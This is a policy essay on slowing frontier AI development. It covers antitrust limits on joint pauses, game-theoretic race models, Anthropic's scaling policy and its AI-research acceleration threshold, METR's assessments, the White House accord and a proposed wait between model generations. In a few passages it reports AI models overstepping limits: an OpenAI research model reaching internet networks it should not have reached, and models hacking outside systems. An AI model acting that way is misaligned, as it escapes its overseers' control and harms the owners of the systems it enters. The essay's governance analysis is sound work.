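A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, but it gives up much less if they slow down too. Permission to coordinate therefore lowers G without costing the government any money. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. American antitrust law is an obstacle to an agreement among developers to do so.

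Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but they generally condemn a bare agreement to limit output without hearing any justification. A joint pause in training resembles such an agreement. Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might not accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, calling the argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Act.

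Felstead applies the law to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models until the first developer has fixed the problem. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but none can rely on the others to pause. A formal agreement is more reliable but legally much riskier. The scheme is easier to defend if each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, though one developer's failed test would still hold back another's product. The notifications, checks and consequences that make the scheme work are also the evidence that an agreement exists.

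In September, Amodei asked for "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" in a footnote quoted in Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The coordination he had in mind could limit training compute, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. Reports differ on how broad an exemption the companies want. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as narrow, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption.

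Officials have offered less. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work but promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* sets out the milder options, including new guidelines and business-review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan.

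Neither would bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and a plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect triple damages. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission's model is a 2014 statement on sharing information about cyberattacks. It covered technical details such as the signatures of known threats, but not output or release dates, which are the subject of a joint slowdown. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026.

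Critics suspect the companies' motives. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the *Washington Monthly*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* explains how a safety agreement could exclude competitors, since a company that helps set the threshold for a dangerous capability also influences whether a rival's model can pass it. This worry is more serious without a public threshold, because the companies would have to set one themselves and officials would have nothing to compare it with.

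Felstead's preferred solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. Developers that stop because the law requires it are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. But Congress would first have to specify the thresholds.

### Reward and punishment in a model of the race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2021) compares the two approaches in a mathematical model of an AI race. Two teams compete for a large prize over many rounds. A safe team moves at speed 1 and takes precautions in every round, which slightly reduce its payoff. An unsafe team takes none and moves at speed s, which is greater than 1. An unsafe team that wins has probability p_r of losing everything in a disaster. Over time, teams tend to copy whichever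 strategy earns more.

Suppose s = 1.5, p_r = 50 percent and the prize is worth 100 per round at safe speed. If we ignore the smaller payments along the way, two safe teams share the prize and earn 50 each. An unsafe team racing a safe one always finishes first but keeps the prize only half the time, so it earns 0.5 × 1.5 × 100 = 75 on average and its rival earns nothing. Two unsafe teams earn 37.5 each on average. Each team therefore does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both were safe.

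Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when the risk, p_r, exceeds 1 − 1/s. Safe behaviour spreads without help only when the risk is higher still, above 1 − 1/(3s). These two conditions divide the model into three regions.

| Region | Disaster risk if s = 1.5 | Better for the teams together | What spreads unaided | Effect of punishment | Effect of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Leaves safe behaviour in place | Leaves safe behaviour in place |
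| II | 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Reduces unsafe behaviour, usually at least as well as reward | Reduces it, most when help is very effective |
| III | Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Can suppress useful risk-taking | Does no harm |

Teams provide the incentives themselves by giving up some of their own speed to slow unsafe rivals or help safe ones. They might punish a rival by refusing to collaborate, or reward one by sharing staff or knowledge. In one case where rewards work well, the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the receiver gains 3. Two safe teams that help each other then move at 1 + 3 − 1.5 = 2.5, faster than an unsafe team, and they can outcompete unsafe teams once the risk exceeds 44 percent instead of 78 percent. But a safe team does better still if it accepts help and gives none, so teams that give rewards stay rare. A government that provided the reward would not have this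 problem, because it is not in the race.

Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and that punishment is more effective when the risk is known to be high. This advice depends on region III, where speed is better for society and punishment does harm. The region is large because a disaster in the model hurts only the team that caused it. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by ten times the value of the prize, speed would be better for society only below a risk of about 3 percent, instead of 33 percent. The case for preferring rewards is therefore much weaker for the catastrophes that training limits are meant to prevent.

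The model also assumes that each team can see whether the other took precautions in the last round. This assumption matters for rewards because the reward is extra speed. Speeding up a safe team is harmless by definition in the model, but a government that wrongly judged a real developer to be safe would be speeding up a dangerous one. A companion paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), acknowledges that punishing only under the right conditions would require knowing the risk and the speed beforehand, and turns to voluntary pledges instead.

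More recent modelling suggests that companies can sometimes benefit from a limit without a separate reward for accepting it. In Laufer and colleagues' 2025 model, a standard that bound two companies made each more profitable. But those companies were partners in one product, whereas frontier developers compete for the same customers.

### Paying without a threshold

Payments for accepting a limit are wasted on developers that would have stayed under it anyway. If California had paid developers in 2026 to keep each training run below 10^26 FLOP, it would have paid Anthropic for most of the Claude models it released that year, which by McCandlish's account were already under that limit. If a government pays $250 million to each of five developers and three would have complied without payment, it spends $1.25 billion to change the behaviour of two, or $625 million each. That is more than three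 times what either would have gained by breaking the limit. To avoid the waste, the government would need to know what each company had planned to do, which is the information a company has most reason to misstate.

A developer could also collect a reward through token compliance, without giving anything up. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doesn't know how to specify one that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game if they wanted to. An outside evaluator could check whether the compliance is real, but whoever grants the reward would then have to trust the evaluator. Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, and an evaluator with that much at stake may hesitate to report that its client has failed to earn a reward.

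A payment that grows with the danger avoided gives companies a reason to exaggerate that danger. A developer could claim that it chose not to train an extraordinarily powerful model, and nobody could test the claim. A similar suspicion has come up in the antitrust debate, where AI Central cites a ProMarket analysis that accused AI firms of overstating security risks to justify restricting access to their models. Penalties may discourage such exaggeration, because a developer that tells one agency its next run would be catastrophic gives another agency evidence for a stop order.

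One advantage of rewards over penalties is that they put the burden of proof on the developer. To stop a model under the FRONTIER Act, the government has to show an imminent catastrophic risk. To earn a reward, the developer has to show that it met the conditions, and if it can't, it loses the bonus but stays in business. A reward also gives a company a reason to open its records, which even an honest company may withhold when a penalty is vague. The government can also pay for steps it can observe, such as admitting an evaluator before a run begins, without first deciding how dangerous the run is.

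But companies can turn a reward down. The developers most likely to accept are those with the least to give up, including some that were already cautious. A developer whose leaders believe that automating AI research first is worth trillions of dollars will refuse a $250 million reward, and if its rivals accept, its lead will grow.

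## Developers' own commitments

A developer that turns down a reward for restraint may still promise restraint. The promise works like an overseer's threat, except that the developer arranges its own penalty. For this to work, the developer must lose more by breaking the promise than it would gain, and outsiders must be able to detect the breach.

### What holds a company to its word

Publishing a pledge is the easiest way to make it binding. A company that breaks a published pledge risks losing customers, staff and political goodwill, but it can often avoid the embarrassment by changing the pledge first. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. The company promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, and Obsolete's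 *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept this promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that it had defined which capabilities would require ASL-4, but the original promise had also covered tests for warning signs. Its public list of policy versions did not highlight the change, although it linked to a marked-up document that discussed it.

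A contract gives another party the right to enforce a developer's promise. A developer could agree to pay an insurer or a large customer if it trains a model past a stated limit. But the other party can also release the developer from the promise, like the third party in Schelling's house example, and those who did not sign the contract generally cannot sue over it.

A company can also hand some decisions to people who don't profit from its sales. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, elects some of the company's directors. According to Anthropic's record of policy changes, since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and the reviewers need its approval. These review powers help the trust learn about a dangerous training run but don't let it stop one.

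Outside auditors can tell the public whether a company kept its commitments, provided the company lets them publish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any of it. It redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. But under such terms the public sees only the reviews the company allows, so a favourable review is weaker evidence than it seems. METR's newer agreement with Anthropic has no veto.

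A law can impose fines for broken commitments, as California's SB 53 does, but in Anthropic's case those fines apply to the separate framework it wrote for the state, not to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### If-then commitments

Most developers' safety policies have used if-then commitments, which tie safeguards to what a model can do. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and described it the next year in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, written for the Carnegie Endowment. A commitment of this kind has four steps:

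1. The developer names a "tripwire", a capability that would make a model dangerous without further safeguards.
2. It states which safeguards a model with that capability must have.
3. It tests its models as they improve, and acts when they come near the tripwire instead of waiting until they cross it.
4. If the safeguards are not ready, it delays releasing the model or developing it further.

Karnofsky's main example was a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The tripwire was the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer whose model could do this would have to reliably prevent even determined users from getting such advice, and make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights. A developer that could not do both should not release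 the model or even store it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs.

In the ideal test of this tripwire, ordinary people would try to build and release a real weapon with the model's help, and testers would compare them with a group that had no model. Since nobody can run that experiment, Karnofsky suggested substitutes. Volunteers could attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless pathogen. Other volunteers could get help from a human expert over Slack, which would show where advice matters most, and testers could then ask a model the questions those volunteers had asked. The cheapest option was a set of questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on them is probably not a useful weapons adviser, though it could do well and still be unable to guide someone through the work.

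The commitment was attractive because people could agree on it without agreeing on when the danger would arrive. Someone who expected dangerous models within a year would expect strict safeguards soon, while someone who thought such models would never come would expect to pay only for a few tests.

Anthropic's commitment worked once, at ASL-3. In its announcement of version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says the commitment led it to develop better filters for requests about weapons. It turned on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at reasonable cost, and applied them even when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold.

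The tests did less to persuade anyone else. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would prompt other companies and governments to act, but it had a weak case to put to them because it was itself unsure how high the risk was.

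### From pausing alone to pausing together

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each pledged to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and faces no penalty for breaking the pledge.

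Three of the signatories already had relatively detailed frameworks, and each mentioned pausing.

| Developer | Wording on pausing in 2024 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only models rated "high" or below after safeguards "can be developed further" | Weakened: the 2025 revision kept a halt for "critical" capabilities but let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a risky system |
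| Google DeepMind | "we would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols" | Optional from the start, because the second half offers an alternative to pausing |
| Anthropic | A commitment to pause deployment and development as needed until safeguards were ready | Dropped as a unilateral duty in February 2026; pausing remains an option |

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions limit the damage, but OpenAI itself judges whether it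 has met them. If every developer adopted the same clause, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their requirements.

Anthropic's change went further. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could deploy or store a model only if its capabilities were far enough below the next threshold or the stricter safeguards were in place. The February 2026 rewrite split the policy into what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and stricter recommendations for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It describes Anthropic's detailed safety plans as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", on which the company will grade itself.

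Anthropic mainly argued that one company's pause might make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. A single company may also be unable to implement some of the stricter safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states is currently impossible and will probably need help from national security agencies.

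The argument has some force, but it applied equally in 2023, when competition was already a reason not to stop alone. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. He also accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post wrote that, in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

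Anthropic replaced the old pledge with what it calls competitor-contingent commitments. It aims to follow the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This removes the fear of falling behind, but it makes the commitments depend on evidence about rivals' safeguards, and developers mostly keep that evidence secret. Two developers that each wait to be confident about the other could both keep training indefinitely, even if both would prefer to stop. In April Anthropic also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, a freedom any company has without a policy.

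### The "dramatic acceleration" threshold

The most important threshold left in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic treats it as met in either of two cases. In one, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the other, AI progress undergoes "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions of its own:

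- Anthropic must "observe or expect" that its models' overall capabilities are improving at double the earlier rate.
- The new rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computation.
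- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy could be read as referring to a doubling of either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic ruled out the productivity reading in April. Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling productivity. In the policy's example, computation and better algorithms each normally contribute a threefold improvement in a year, for a ninefold improvement in all. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold improvement. If computation still contributes only a factor of 3, algorithms have to contribute a factor of 27, or three years' worth of their normal progress.

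Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to achieve this. She assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computation for experiments, so the labour required rises with the square of the speed-up. Tripling the pace of progress therefore requires researchers to work nine times as fast. On the same assumptions, researchers working only twice as fast would produce about a 14-fold improvement in a year, far short of 81-fold, so a threshold based on productivity would have been crossed much earlier.

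Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had by July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it "plausible" that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. At that rate, Anthropic would make two years of progress in about 12 months and 6 days. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

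METR estimated that the pace in October was roughly double the earlier rate. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, gives a benchmark estimate of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted by thezvi. The next day, Cotra wrote that, based on her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was speaking for herself, and she had not taken part in the study or seen the redacted evidence.

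Her reading is reasonable, but the published numbers don't settle it. Strictly, 1.9 is less than 2, and Toby Ord got a factor of only 1.4 from the same scores, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains. He pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump, and that the trend looks less steep without it. The researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had not redacted. METR has said that the redacted part made it take the doubling more seriously.

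The baseline is also debatable. METR compared the new pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers noticeably by 2025, the pace without AI was slower than the comparison assumes, and the acceleration is greater than it shows. Anthropic was fairly confident in August that the 2025 speedup had other causes, though it thought AI had become a key factor in sustaining that speedup.

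### Anthropic's verdict on itself

Zinner compared three versions of the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had happened to it before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it reported that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

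The day before, Anthropic had written in a document published with Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's direction. Taking expectations into account also makes sense, because benchmark scores show faster research only after the research has produced a model, so a company that waited for the scores would act late. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic redacted METR's account of its forecasts, and it did not tell investors which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

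Anthropic eventually acknowledged breaking a promise it had written itself, even though it held most of the evidence and stood to bear the consequences. This counts against the prediction that no developer would ever admit to breaking its own commitment. Anthropic may have had an extra reason to be candid, because US securities law makes companies liable for misleading statements in a prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. On November 5, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, had promised a report "in the coming weeks" on how the company was measuring up to the policy and on new safety measures, according to a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced.

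Under Anthropic's own plans, the admission also did not require a pause in training. At this threshold, the plans call for ambitious research on security, records of all critical AI development that other AI systems search for suspicious behaviour, systematic tests of its models' conduct, and an in-house search for jailbreaks that outperforms the outsiders who look for them in exchange for rewards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished a version of this last task, limited to chemical and biological weapons, on October 6, almost three months early.

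Under the stricter recommendations for the industry, a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that neither state-backed groups nor its own employees, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has not committed to meeting this standard unilaterally. In its filing, it wrote only that it was evaluating the implications of having met the threshold.

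If crossing the line had meant halting all training for six months, the same evidence could have supported a different verdict. METR's range runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a company that wanted to stop whenever a doubling was a serious possibility would have stopped already, while one that wanted near-certainty could wait until the bottom of the range passed 2. Both could honestly say they were following the policy. In Schelling's house example, everyone can tell from the sale price whether the buyer has lost his bet. Anthropic's threshold has no equivalent, so the outcome effectively depends on the standard of proof, which Anthropic chooses for now.

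An outside judge would help even without a more precise definition of the threshold. The policy could let METR or the Long-Term Benefit Trust declare the threshold met, and state in advance how sure they must be to do so. The judges would still disagree about the evidence, but the developer would no longer be judging its own training runs.

### Pauses without a trigger

Developers took some of their most disruptive steps of 2026 without a published threshold requiring them. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, its frontier training now runs without live internet access. Axios had reported a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning in August. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining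 run by at least six weeks.

OpenAI's decision to pause was easier than Anthropic's verdict on acceleration because it followed a specific incident. One of OpenAI's models had reached a network it should not have reached, so the company didn't have to estimate how dangerous its models were in general. Repairing the containment was also a natural condition for resuming. A pause like this works only for problems that become apparent while there is still time to fix them.

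Anthropic's delay is harder to assess. If its research now moves twice as fast as before, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have earlier, so it could be a real sacrifice. But the delay applied to pretraining, and a company can continue reinforcement learning on existing models and prepare better methods for the postponed run. Outsiders also have trouble measuring a delay without knowing when the run would otherwise have begun. An evaluator who had seen the original schedule could confirm that Anthropic had given something up.

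Both steps are better evidence of willingness to slow down than a promise would be, because the companies gave something up to take them. But a developer deciding whether to hold back has to predict what its rivals will do, and an unexplained pause of eleven days or six weeks is little help in predicting what either company will do next time.

### The White House accord

On September 29, during OpenAI's pause, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of oversight they agreed to:

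1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also make sure that its models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
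4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The arrangement usefully covers training as well as finished products, and gives specific people at each company the job of finding problems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The second layer might have mattered there, since a board committee that received such warnings directly could not easily claim ignorance later.

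But the accord sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, and no penalty for ignoring its auditor. A developer could set up all four layers, learn from each of them that a run was dangerous, and continue. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, and agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

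OpenAI lost eleven days of its most advanced work when it paused, and no other company was bound to do the same. The accord binds six companies, at least morally, but could cost them little beyond auditors' fees. A stronger agreement would bind the same group and impose a substantial penalty for breaking it. For example, each company could publish its auditor's findings and pay a fixed sum into a fund for every serious problem still unresolved after 30 days. The companies would then need to agree only on what the auditor had found and whether it had been fixed.

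### Punishing only those who signed

Han and colleagues' model of voluntary commitments shows why letting companies choose whether to sign can work better than punishing everyone who takes risks, even though it seems to let the most reckless escape. The model extends their earlier one of an AI race between safe and unsafe teams.

Before the race, each of two teams can now offer to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and each pays a small cost to make it. A team that signs and then acts unsafely faces a sanction that slows it down, while a team that refuses to sign may take risks freely. The teams can follow five strategies:

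| Strategy | Offers to commit? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional safe team | Yes | Acts safely if the other signs, unsafely if not; leaves punishment to others |
| Punisher | Yes | Does the same, but also punishes a partner that breaks the agreement |
| Unconditional safe team | No | Always acts safely |
| Dishonest team | Yes | Signs, then acts unsafely |
| Honest risk-taker | No | Refuses to sign and acts unsafely |

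In the earlier example, with a 50 percent risk of disaster, teams had an incentive to be unsafe because an unsafe team earned 75 against a safe one, while two safe teams earned 50 each. But a conditional team is always unsafe against a team that refuses to sign, so the refuser earns 37.5 instead of 75. It would earn about 50 by signing.

The remaining temptation is to sign and cheat. In the settings that Han and colleagues use, a sanction cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If a public institution imposes the sanction, the honest team continues at speed 1 and wins. If the honest team has to punish the cheat itself, it also slows down. If punishing slows it by 0.3, it still wins, at 0.7 to 0.5. If punishing slows it by 1, it stops and the cheat wins slowly, but the cheat earns only about 25, half of what it would have earned by keeping its word.

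If the risk of disaster is only 10 percent, two unsafe teams would earn 67.5 each, more than the 50 they would earn by being safe, so in the model, society is better off if they hurry. A rule against all risk-taking would slow them down for no benefit, whereas with voluntary commitments they don't sign. Leaving aside the small cost of committing, teams gain by signing together when the risk is above 33 percent, which is also when safety becomes better for them jointly. A regulator who punishes only broken commitments therefore doesn't have to know the risk.

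The teams do have to know it, though. The two points coincide only because a disaster in the model harms only the team that caused it. If a disaster also caused the harm to outsiders assumed earlier, society would want safety above a risk of about 3 percent, but signing would still benefit the teams only above 33 percent. Between those levels, the teams would refuse to sign and would race, and nobody could punish them. For catastrophic risks, voluntary commitments can therefore add to a compulsory rule but can't replace it.

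A race among more than two teams would add a further problem. In a race between two, the honest team can respond to a refusal by racing as well. If five developers sign and a sixth refuses, the five must choose between letting it gain ground and abandoning an agreement that was working among them. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's conditional pledges raise the same problem, because neither company has published a precise rule for how many holdouts would release it from its commitment.

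Like the earlier model, this one assumes that teams can observe each other's precautions. A mistaken sanction would stop an honest team completely, since it takes 1 unit of speed from a team moving at speed 1. If we ignore what a team might gain when its partner is wrongly sanctioned, signing in the example is worth 50 times the chance of avoiding a false accusation. That is less than the 37.5 a team can expect by refusing once the chance of a false accusation exceeds 25 percent. Companies could agree fairly reliably on whether one of them had admitted an evaluator or begun a run before an agreed date. But METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still could not say with confidence whether the company's progress had doubled, so a pledge that depended on such a judgement would expose honest signatories to mistaken sanctions.

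## Limits that need no agreed measure of danger

An overseer can base a limit entirely on facts that an inspector can check without estimating danger, such as the date a run begins. It can make a developer wait a fixed number of days or regulate every company that spends above a fixed amount. It can also refuse permission until the developer has justified its request, or keep all developers near the level that existing models have reached.

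### A line that everyone can see

The smallest nuclear weapons are no more powerful than the largest conventional bombs, so the line between them is partly arbitrary. But the line is easy to see, and countries have respected it. In *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) celebrated six decades in which no country had exploded a nuclear weapon in war. In a newspaper article the same year, Schelling (2005) noted that the Soviet Union had fought a long and disastrous war in Afghanistan without using one.

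Some officials thought the line between nuclear and conventional weapons made no sense. *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech* recounts that in February 1953 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wanted to "break down this false distinction". The argument came up again over the neutron bomb, which kills people without doing much damage to buildings. Even a reasonable exception can do harm if it makes the line less clear, and opponents argued that the bomb would blur this "firebreak". In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *The most spectacular event of the past half century* (2026), Schelling called their argument surely valid, whether or not it should have been decisive.

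AI rules can use dates and company accounts to set similarly clear limits. But countries around the world can detect a nuclear explosion, whereas a company uses its models on its own servers. Even when it is clear what counts as a violation of an AI rule, someone still has to look for violations.

### A wait between generations

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that when a new model advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to make future models more capable. The wait starts when training ends, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). During the wait, Anthropic can still use the model for security and safety research if it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

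Amodei wants a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. All frontier developers would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next, which would give people time to study it. Developers could still use AI to help with research. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it. It would apply to models with significantly higher capabilities, according to the passage translated in Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

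An inspector can easily count 90 days but needs to know when to start. A developer could call a run unfinished while already using saved copies of the model for research. Under a stricter rule, no saved copy could help build other models until it was 90 days old, and the developer would register a digital fingerprint of each copy to prove its age. This would also delay trivial updates, but nobody would have to decide when training had ended.

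The inspector also has to know what the model did during the wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay by a software developer, objects that Anthropic has not said who will check the 14-day wait, who will record which jobs used the new model, or who will publish that record. An embedded evaluator with access to the company's computing logs could do the checking and recording.

The exemption for safety research is harder to police. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety, although Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge. The firebreak argument supports a narrower exemption that lets researchers run experiments on the new model but doesn't let the model do research of its own. Computing logs would show the difference fairly well. The drawback is that safety teams would have to work with an older assistant for 90 days while they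 were trying to understand a more capable model.

### Which models have to wait

Anthropic's rule covers models that "advance the frontier", so somebody has to decide which ones do. If the frontier means the best model anywhere, a company can't be sure whether its own model advances it, because its rivals have unreleased models. Only the leader would have to wait, so a company in second place could catch up. That would reduce the reward for rushing to be first, but it would also give each developer a reason to report that its new model was slightly worse than a rival's.

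If the frontier means a developer's own best model, each developer waits after each of its own advances, and no one has to compare companies. But the phrase "significantly higher" then leaves a loophole for small steps. If a gain of 5 points on some index counts as significant, a developer could improve its model by 4 points at a time and never wait. The overseer could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait, so that a second 4-point step would bring the total gain to 8. The overseer would still need an index to measure the gains. Giving every saved copy its own waiting period would remove that need.

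Extending a wait raises the problem of the missing threshold more directly, because an agency that can add months whenever a model seems too dangerous needs some idea of what too dangerous means. It could instead extend the wait only until someone has finished a specified task, such as an outside investigation. METR spent 78 days on its investigation at Anthropic, so a 90-day wait would have been long enough, but a 60-day or 14-day wait would not. This is a reason to choose 90 days that doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is, though a company could prolong the investigation by withholding documents.

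No bill includes the wait yet. In October, while defending Anthropic's draft bill, Anthony Cimino of Anthropic said the company's ideas on pacing were so new that it was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language (quoted in thezvi).

### What a 90-day wait does to the pace

A developer might produce a new generation every 120 days and immediately put each model to work on its successor. In the two years after finishing one model, it would complete six more, the last on day 720.

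Suppose a law then imposes a 90-day wait. If all work on the successor stops during the wait, each cycle takes 210 days and the developer completes three generations. In practice some work would continue, because staff can prepare data and do research with the previous model. If such work continues for half of the wait, the wait adds only 45 days to the cycle, and the developer completes four generations.

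| Rule | Days per generation | Generations completed in 730 days |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 120 | 6 |
| 14-day wait, no overlap | 134 | 5 |
| 90-day wait, half overlapping | 165 | 4 |
| 90-day wait, no overlap | 210 | 3 |

The 14-day wait slows the developer by about a tenth. The table makes it look more effective than it is because the sixth generation arrives 84 days late, which happens to push it past the end of the second year.

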